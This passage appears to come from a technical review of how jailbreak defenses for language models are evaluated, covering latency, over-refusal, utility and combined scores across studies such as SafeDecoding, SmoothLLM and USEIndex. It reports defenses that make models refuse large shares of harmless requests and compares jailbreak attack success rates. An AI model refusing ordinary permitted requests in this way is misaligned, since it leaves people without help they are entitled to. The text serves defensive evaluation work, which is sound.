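VoiceShield made refusals 30% faster because it blocked 46% of them before the model ran. It made answered requests 4% slower, so its effect on average latency depends on the share of requests the system refuses.

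The defensive prompt cut the time for answered requests by 30%, from 6.35 to 4.45 seconds, which Feng and colleagues attribute to shorter answers. These times include the judge that evaluated each reply, which a user would not wait for. Without the judge, the time fell from 5.35 to 4.05 seconds. The models generated text at nearly the same speed in both cases, about 19 and 18 ms per token, so shorter replies account for most of the difference.

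It is less certain that the prompt shortens answers. Only two requests got answers from all ten models under the defensive prompt, compared with 23 without a defense, and those two may be requests that need short answers. The prompt also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests, averaged over the models, from 17.1% to 46.1%, so the faster replies don't show that the defense is efficient.

An evaluator can separate these effects with two measurements. The first forces both systems to write the same number of tokens, which isolates the delay the defense adds. The second lets them stop naturally on harmless requests that both answered, which shows how long users wait. A defense that makes a reasoning model reason less would also look faster in the second measurement, so the evaluator should count reasoning tokens separately.

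### What published timing protocols can show

Three recent studies timed their defenses in different ways. None of these defenses mixes token probabilities as SafeDecoding does, so their overheads are not a guide to SafeDecoding's.

*DoubtProbe* reports the most carefully controlled timing comparison. Its tests ran one request at a time, nearly always on a self-hosted Qwen2.5-72B server, and gave each defense a warm-up prompt first. They then timed five harmless and five harmful prompts three times each, interleaving the defenses so that a change in server load would affect them all. Total time rose by 5% with DoubtProbe, 24% with RAIN (the only decoding-time defense of the three) and 1,307% with SmoothLLM.

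This protocol controls for changes in the server but not for the choice of prompts. At temperature 0, repeating a prompt should produce nearly the same text, so the 15 timings in each group cover only five distinct answers. The self-reminder's result suggests that the choice of prompts matters. It added 22% to the total time, while Xu and colleagues found that a reminder added only 1% to the time per token. A few extra lines in the prompt are unlikely to explain the gap, so the answers probably became longer, or the ten prompts were unusual. The published table also gives only one figure for each defense, so readers cannot separate the results for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones.

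Testing one request at a time also favours DoubtProbe, which analyses the prompt in parallel with generating the answer. This hardly delays the answer on an idle server, but it takes processor time from other requests when the server is busy.

Liu, Wu and Sakuma (2026), in *Capability-Routed Guard*, describe a system that calls a smaller model to separate the user's real task from manipulative context before the request reaches the main model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They timed only harmful requests that a defense had stopped, because attack programs end after a successful jailbreak, so timing the whole attack would make a weak defense look fast. On these requests, their guard took about as long as the defenses IntentionReasoner and Goal Priority, and was substantially faster than Answer-Then-Check and SecurityLingua.

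Timing only the attacks a defense stops removes one bias but adds another, because each defense's average then covers different prompts. Against the CoT-Hijacking attack, Answer-Then-Check stopped 5% of attempts and the guard of Liu and colleagues stopped 88%. Answer-Then-Check's average time on that attack would therefore cover only a few prompts, probably the easiest to stop. The measure also leaves out harmless requests. The guard can block a harmful prompt without running the main model, but a harmless one usually must go through the smaller model, the main model and a final check.

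Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, tested a defense for models that accept images. A small classifier scores the input, then passes it on, refuses it, or inserts harmless examples into the prompt. The table gives the average time per sample.

| Model | Undefended (s) | Defended (s) | Added (s) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
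| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.96 | 1.11 | 0.15 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.34 | 1.52 | 0.18 | 13.4% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 2.11 | 2.34 | 0.23 | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 2.86 | 3.13 | 0.27 | 9.4% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the falling percentage to the classifier taking nearly the same time whatever the main model. This can be only part of the explanation, because the added time rose from 0.13 to 0.27 seconds. A constant 0.13 seconds would have added 4.5% on the largest model. The rest of the added time probably comes from the main model reading the inserted examples, so it depends on how many inputs receive them. The table does not show the mix of harmful and harmless inputs.

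Some papers time only the intervention. *BarrierSteer* (2026) reports 2.40 ms per token on the small model Qwen2-1.5B for a method that adjusts hidden states, counting only the tokens that trigger an adjustment. A 400-token answer would take 960 ms longer if every token triggered one and 48 ms longer if 5% did. To calculate the delay for users, an operator needs to know what share of tokens trigger the adjustment on harmless requests.

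### Few papers report the time to first token

Published timings of decoding-time jailbreak defenses rarely include the time to the first token. The timings for SafeDecoding, SSD and D-STT are ratios of average time per token, those for value-filtered decoding are in tokens per second, and those for SafeProbing and claim-based stream decoding are times per answer. None of these measures separates the time to the first token from the time for the rest of the answer.

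*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses token mixing to limit copying rather than jailbreaks. It mixes the probabilities of a main model with those of a model trained only on openly licensed text. Both models read the prompt before the answer starts, and the method limits the main model's influence more strictly if that model seems to have memorised the prompt. With a 70-billion-parameter main model and a 1.8-billion-parameter second model, He and colleagues report an overall slowdown of about 1.1 times. They don't report the wait for the first word separately, but the second model is so small that its prefill should add little to that wait. This result does not carry over to SafeDecoding, whose expert is as large as its main model.

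A single average latency can hide how much of an improvement comes before the first token. *WGRAMMAR* (2025) studies structured decoding, which forces a model's output into a format such as JSON. Compared with an earlier system, XGrammar, its method cut the added time to first token by a factor of more than 250, but the added time for each later token by a factor of at most 2.33.

Measuring the first wait takes little extra effort. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025), a study of running that model, has it generate one token, prefill included, and takes the median of five trials at a fixed prompt length. This would capture an expert's prefill but miss text that the software holds back. *Shared KV Caching for Replicated 27B Inference* (2026) starts the clock when the user's program sends the request and stops it when the first piece of the answer arrives. That includes any queue, network delay or held-back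 text. The decoding speed comes from the remaining tokens:

decoding speed = (number of output tokens − 1) / (arrival time of last token − arrival time of first token).

A server may send several tokens in one message, which can distort this speed. The distortion would be severe for a defense that releases text in blocks, so the evaluator should also record the longest pause between messages.

Requests in one server session share the same conditions, so even thousands of them do not guarantee a reliable comparison. *Shared KV Caching for Replicated 27B Inference* used only two pairs of independently restarted sessions, so it reports the observed differences without confidence intervals or claims of significance. To detect a small delay, an evaluator should restart the server several times, alternate between the defended and undefended systems, and treat each restart as one observation.

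## Weighing protection against all the costs

After measuring how a defense affects refusals, answer quality, computation and waiting time, an evaluator has to decide whether the protection justifies those effects. Some researchers combine the measurements into one score to make this easier. In a large comparison from September 2026, one model got the same combined score with SafeDecoding as with no defense, although SafeDecoding made it refuse more than six times as many harmless requests.

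### A comparison of sixteen defenses

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen defenses inside an agent, a program in which a language model can call tools before it answers. The sixteen include two decoding-time methods described earlier, SafeDecoding and SafeProbing. In every test, Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that reasons before it answers, chose which tools to call. Either Qwen3.5-4B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then wrote the final answer. The average attack success rates quoted earlier for Llama-3.1-8B come from this survey.

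Refusals, answer quality and time come from XSTest. For jailbreaks, Mia and colleagues applied nine attacks to 50 other harmful requests, with Llama as the answering model. GPT-5-mini judged the replies, and they also checked the jailbreak results by hand. The main formulas are:

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused in full or in part / all harmless requests

utility = (relevance + response quality + helpfulness) / 3

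An attack counts as successful only if the reply gives instructions, code or specific methods that a person could act on. The judge scored the three parts of utility only on the harmless prompts.

### SafeDecoding on two models

The table compares each model without a defense and with SafeDecoding.

| Measure | Qwen, undefended | Qwen, SafeDecoding | Llama, undefended | Llama, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
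| Harmless requests refused | 2.4% | 15.6% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Plain harmful requests helped | 3.67% | 4.19% | 2.51% | 4.50% |
| Average success of nine attacks | not tested | not tested | 34.00% | 17.56% |
| Utility | 76.35% | 57.13% | 76.00% | 75.21% |
| Response time | 72.4 s | 32.0 s | 13.6 s | 14.6 s |
| Total tokens | 2,286 | 610 | 298 | 307 |
| Reasoning tokens | 1,020 | 11 | not available | not available |

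On Llama, SafeDecoding halved the attacks' success rate. Refusals of harmless requests fell by four, which could be chance on a set of this size, and utility barely changed. Total response time makes the slowdown look smaller than it was, because it includes about 8.6 seconds in which the other model chose its tools. The time to write the final answer rose 26%, from 4.28 to 5.39 seconds.

The number of harmless prompts that Qwen refused rose from 6 to 39, and its response-quality score fell from 67.32% to 40.48%. Refusals cannot account for all of that fall, so the remaining answers must also have become worse. Even if all 39 refused prompts had scored 100% before and 0% afterwards, the average would have dropped by 15.6 points, but it dropped by 26.8.

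The likely cause is that SafeDecoding suppressed most of the model's reasoning. An expert trained on direct refusals would push the first two tokens towards the opening of an answer, so the model would skip its chain of thought. Mia and colleagues do not investigate this. An evaluator could test it by running the undefended model with reasoning turned off. If refusals and quality changed about as much as they did under SafeDecoding, the lost reasoning would explain most of the damage.

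There is also no evidence that Qwen gained any protection. The rates for plain harmful requests correspond to 7 and 8 of 191 usable replies, and Mia and colleagues did not run the nine attacks with Qwen as the answering model.

### Why the two scores are equal

Mia and colleagues first rescale every measure across the undefended model and the sixteen defenses, so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 100:

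rescaled value = 100 × (value − worst) / (best − worst).

They then average the rescaled values within three groups. Security is the average of attack success on plain harmful requests, over-refusal, and accuracy, which is the share of all prompts handled correctly. Utility is the single measure defined above. For Qwen, efficiency is 40% response time, 30% total tokens and 30% reasoning tokens. For Llama, it is 60% response time and 40% total tokens. The combined score is the average of the three groups. For Qwen, the published tables and formulas give these results:

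| Group | Undefended | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 97.1 | 87.1 |
| Utility | 93.5 | 70.0 |
| Efficiency | 62.8 | 96.3 |
| Combined | 84.5 | 84.5 |

SafeDecoding lost 33.5 points on security and utility combined and gained 33.5 on efficiency. Reasoning tokens contributed 19.2 points of that gain, and total tokens, which include reasoning tokens, contributed another 12.3. Response time fell from 72 to 32 seconds but contributed only 2.0 points, because the scale also covered SmoothLLM's 825 seconds per request.

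The tie disappears with small changes to the scoring:

| Scoring rule | Undefended | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Without reasoning tokens (time 60%, total tokens 40%) | 88.8 | 84.1 |
| Efficiency weighted at a quarter instead of a third | 87.2 | 83.0 |
| Without SmoothLLM in the comparison | 81.8 | 84.5 |

The last row is the most troubling. Removing SmoothLLM changes nothing about Qwen or SafeDecoding, but it puts SafeDecoding 2.7 points ahead.

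The combined score also leaves out the nine attacks, since its security group uses only XSTest. On Llama, the undefended model therefore scores higher than SafeDecoding, 96.5 to 95.2, even though SafeDecoding halved the attacks' success rate. Replacing the rate for plain harmful requests with the average for the nine attacks would put SafeDecoding ahead, 91.5 to 86.5.

### Rows that need checking

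Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, which repeatedly tests the prompt with random parts removed, both refused every harmless prompt on Qwen as well as on Llama. Prompt Guard's result is surprising because the guardrail survey *SoK* tested it on 1,000 harmless requests from OR-Bench, and the published score implies that it blocked only about 2% to 5% of them. A different prompt set is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so one of the two studies probably used a wrong threshold or misread the classifier's labels.

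The Prompt Guard timings are also odd. With Qwen, the final answer took 62.0 seconds, almost as long as the 63.4 seconds without a defense, although the model wrote no reasoning tokens. A filter that blocks a prompt should return its stock refusal almost at once.

On Qwen, Mia and colleagues also report the same counts, 2,281.00 total tokens and 1,059.25 reasoning tokens, for the self-reminder and Self Eval, a defense that has a model check the text for harm. The two defenses' times and utility scores differ, so at least one pair of counts is probably a copying error. The self-reminder has the highest combined score on Qwen, 86.8 against 85.0 for SafeProbing, but it would lose first place if it used about 210 more reasoning tokens per answer than reported.

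Mia and colleagues warn that a defense can look efficient by refusing prompts. Yet they score Prompt Guard at 43.8 on Qwen, while their formula gives a score of 39.2 for PARDEN, which answered half of the harmless prompts.

### USEBench and USEIndex

Mai, Hong and colleagues, in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025), avoid part of this problem by multiplying the components instead of adding them. Their test set, USEBench, has three parts:

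- 570 multiple-choice questions, ten from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a general knowledge test. An answer in the wrong format counts as wrong.
- 520 harmful requests, which they combine with six attacks.
- 500 requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a mosquito. Half carry the label "harmless" and half "controversial".

Qwen2.5-32B judges the replies to the second and third parts. If a reply apologises and then helps, it counts as a successful attack when the request was harmful and as a refusal when the request was harmless. A defense that only adds an apology therefore raises the measured refusal rate without improving the safety score.

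The combined score, USEIndex, is the cube root of three shares multiplied together:

USEIndex = ∛(accuracy × (1 − attack success rate) × (1 − false refusal rate)).

A system that refuses every request has an accuracy of zero, so its index is zero. That is a real advantage over an average.

Mai and colleagues tested seven defenses, none of which works at decoding time, on seven models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. The self-reminder cut the average attack success rate from 41% to 25% but raised the false refusal rate from 15% to 40%, and the index fell from 0.63 to 0.61. In-context defense cut Llama 2's accuracy from 31% to 3% and made it refuse 91% of the harmless requests, often because it was refusing the harmful example the defense had added to the prompt. The same defense raised GPT-4's accuracy from 77% to 82%, possibly because the prompt changes led it to reason at greater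 length.

Two fine-tuning defenses rank first and last, SafeUnlearn with an index of 0.65 and CST with 0.31. Both are hard to compare with the 0.63 for no defense, because that figure averages all seven models, while Mai and colleagues tested SafeUnlearn on two models and CST on one. SafeUnlearn's two models have an undefended index of 0.49, calculated from the published results, so the method raised the index by 0.16 rather than the 0.02 implied by the seven-model average. About half of that gain came from teaching one Mistral model to answer in the required format. CST's model, Llama 3, has an undefended index of 0.81, so CST lowered the index by 0.50 rather than 0.32.

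USEIndex does not measure response time. SmoothLLM scored 0.64, slightly above no defense, although it added 0.83 seconds to the average response. Multiplying the components would not correct the Qwen result either. The geometric mean of the three group scores is 82.9 for the undefended model and 83.7 for SafeDecoding, which still scores higher because the formula counts the lost reasoning as a saving.

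### The security-efficiency-utility framework

*SoK* proposes a framework for guardrails, which are filters outside the model that block a prompt or an answer. It has five measures:

- Attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4o.
- Pass guardrail rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that the guardrail itself fails to flag. It can be high while the attack success rate is low, because the model may refuse what the guardrail missed.
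- Extra delay, the average response time with the guardrail minus the time without it.
- Extra graphics memory, calculated in the same way from the peak use.
- False positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks.

The combined score is the plain average of the measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Security and computation therefore each get two fifths of the weight, and the effect on harmless users gets one fifth.

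These weights strongly affect the ranking. Among thirteen guardrails protecting Llama-3-8B, the version of GuardReasoner that screens prompts had the lowest attack success rate, 13.5%, but ranked last with a score of 0.51. It writes out its reasoning before each verdict, so it is slow and needs a lot of memory. SmoothLLM ranked above it, even though attacks succeeded more often with SmoothLLM (30.3%) than with no guardrail (23.7%).

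The ranking omits the unprotected model, which would score about 0.68 and rank above seven of the thirteen guardrails because it adds no delay, uses no extra memory and produces no false positives. Any table of combined scores should include both the unprotected model and the always-refuse baseline, because a high rank for either means the weights don't suit the decision.

### Limits instead of weights

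An operator can choose a defense without weighting the measures against each other. The operator sets separate limits on lost helpfulness, over-refusal and latency, then picks the defense with the lowest attack success rate among those within the limits. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) also keeps its measures separate, defining safety risk as the share of malicious inputs missed and utility as the share of harmless inputs passed.

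Suppose the limits for the Llama agent are at most 10% over-refusal, at least 74% utility and at most 16 seconds per response. Four of the sixteen defenses meet all three:

| System | Harmless requests refused | Utility | Response time | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8.0% | 76.00% | 13.6 s | 34.00% |
| In-context defense | 7.2% | 76.52% | 13.3 s | 20.22% |
| Self Eval | 5.2% | 77.51% | 14.4 s | 17.78% |
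| SafeDecoding | 6.4% | 75.21% | 14.6 s | 17.56% |
| SafeProbing | 6.4% | 74.61% | 15.5 s | 5.11% |

An operator with these limits would choose SafeProbing. The self-reminder reached a similar attack success rate, 6.44%, but refused 22.0% of the harmless prompts. The choice also depends on the limits, since SafeProbing would miss a utility limit of 75%. But an operator can explain a limit on waiting time to colleagues more easily than a 30% weight on reasoning tokens.

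### Comparing defenses along a curve

SafeDecoding and SafeProbing each refused 16 of 250 harmless prompts on Llama, so their attack success rates can be compared directly. Usually refusal rates differ, and some of one defense's gain in protection may come only from a stricter setting.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used a language model to judge whether text contained a hidden malicious instruction, and tested four wordings of the judge's prompt. The share of attacks the model caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and the share of harmless texts it flagged rose from 1.4% to 18.9%. The model was the same each time, so much of the apparent improvement came from a greater tendency to flag text.

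The same study compared a classifier that reads a model's hidden states with Llama Guard, a widely used safety model, at nearly equal false positive rates (3.7% and 3.0%). The classifier's detection rate was 30.6 percentage points higher on jailbreaks, but it caught only 64.7% of openly harmful requests, compared with 97.4% for Llama Guard. Neither is better overall, and a combined detection rate would depend on the mix of attacks.

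Plots of attack success against refusals show such trade-offs. *ASGuard* (2025) uses one to compare methods for blocking a particular jailbreak on Llama 3.1. Circuit Breaker, which disrupts harmful internal states, cut the attack success rate to 0% but scored only 30.6 on a measure that falls as over-refusal rises. ASGuard's own method lowered the attack success rate by 34 points and scored 71.8. The paper's combined score was less informative than its plot, since in one test a fine-tuned model that refused nearly everything ranked second.

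Dang and colleagues also plot defense success against over-refusal, but with one point for each defense instead of a curve. In an invented example, defense A has two settings and defense B has one:

| Defense | Harmless requests refused | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| A, mild | 2% | 30% |
| A, strong | 8% | 10% |
| B | 5% | 18% |

The table alone doesn't show which defense is better, but mixing A's settings makes a comparison possible. An operator could apply A's strong setting to a random half of requests and its mild setting to the rest, which would give 5% refusals and 20% attack success. A straight line between two tested settings is therefore a fair estimate of what a defense can achieve between them. B has slightly lower attack success than this mix at the same refusal rate. The mix is only useful for comparison, because a real attacker could resend a blocked request until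 the mild setting was applied to it.

Two defenses' curves can cross, with one defense better at a 2% refusal rate and the other at 10%. The evaluator should then compare them at the refusal rate the operator can accept. The evaluator should also check the output text at the strongest settings. When Tran and colleagues varied the strength of safety training, the strongest settings sometimes corrupted the model's output. For a decoding-time defense, the evaluator can plot quality and waiting time separately, using the same runs.

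### When harmful requests are rare

Attack success rates are measured on harmful requests and over-refusal rates on harmless ones, and the two groups differ greatly in size. Suppose an operator receives a million requests and one in 1,000 is harmful. A defense that raises refusals of harmless requests by one percentage point refuses 9,990 more of them. If it also stops 90% of the 1,000 harmful requests, it stops 900, or one for about every 11 additional harmless requests it refuses.

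In general,

harmless refusals per harmful request stopped = (1 − h) × f / (h × s),

where h is the harmful share of requests, f is the rise in the refusal rate on harmless requests, and s is the share of harmful requests that the defense stops and the undefended model would have answered. The table keeps f at one point and s at 90%.

| Harmful requests | Harmless answers lost | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless refusals per harmful request stopped |
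|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,990 | 900 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 90 | 111 |

The 90% figure applies only if the undefended model would answer every harmful request. Current models refuse most plain ones, so the benefit is usually smaller. SafeDecoding lowered the average success rate of attacks on Llama by 16.4 percentage points. If all 1,000 harmful requests were such attacks, it would stop about 164 of them. A one-point rise in refusals would then mean 61 more harmless requests refused for each harmful one stopped.

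A one-point rise is realistic. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that HERALD, a detector that reads how a model's hidden states change from layer to layer, wrongly flagged an average of 1.1% to 1.4% of the prompts in seven harmless benchmarks, depending on the model. The average includes programming and mathematics sets on which HERALD raised no false alarms. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, it flagged 2.9% to 6.1%, which would be about 29,000 to 61,000 requests out of 999,000. XSTest figures can be used as f only after they are corrected for the mix of requests in real traffic.

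The calculation counts all harmful requests equally, although some are more dangerous than others. If the 100 that get through include the ten most dangerous, the defense has prevented little of the danger despite stopping 90% of the requests. Requests from skilled attackers are probably more likely to get through. Graded judgments help a little. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a rule-based defense and scores each response to a malicious prompt from 0 to 10. Across 33 models, the average score fell from 6.65 to 4.48 with the defense, and the share of responses scoring 8 to 10 fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. However, these scores don't measure how much damage a person could do with the response.

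Refusals of harmless requests also differ in seriousness. A nurse who cannot get an answer about a dangerous dose loses more than someone who wanted a joke. Many users can rephrase and try again, though whether that works may depend on luck. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that a defense can look strong overall and still refuse one safe prompt while answering a nearly identical one. A refusal rate of 10% could mean that the model refuses one question in ten however the user words it, or every question in one wording out of ten.

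The defense refuses 11 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, so it is worth those refusals only if answering one harmful request does at least 11 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. Almost anyone would agree that this is true of help with a chemical weapon, but most people would not agree that it is true of a rude joke. This is a reason to apply a strict defense to a few dangerous subjects and a milder one elsewhere.

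Delay and lower quality affect every harmless answer, so each needs its own total. One extra second per response adds about 278 hours of waiting over 999,000 requests.

### What a report on a defense should state

A claim that a defense's side effect is negligible should state a margin, the largest change that counts as negligible. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of whether a faster way of running certain models makes them less safe, treats two rates as equivalent only if the 90% interval for their paired difference lies entirely within ±3 percentage points. The margin should depend on the use, since a 3-point rise in over-refusal would mean refusing 29,970 more of the harmless requests in the million above.

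A report on a decoding-time defense should state:

- The model and its version, the system prompt, the decoding strategy and whether reasoning was on, with the same settings for the undefended model.
- Every strength tested, how the developers chose the recommended one, and the results at each.
- The attack success rate for each attack and for plain harmful requests, with the judge and its instructions.
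- Full refusals, partial refusals and unusable replies on at least two sets of sensitive-sounding requests and one of ordinary requests, with the number of prompts that changed in each direction.
- Answer quality and accuracy on the questions that both systems answered.
- The time to the first token and to the complete answer on harmless requests, the server load, the extra memory, and the number of output and reasoning tokens.
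- The margin and the interval behind any claim that a cost is negligible.
- The formula and all the components of any combined score, with rows for the undefended model and for a system that refuses everything.
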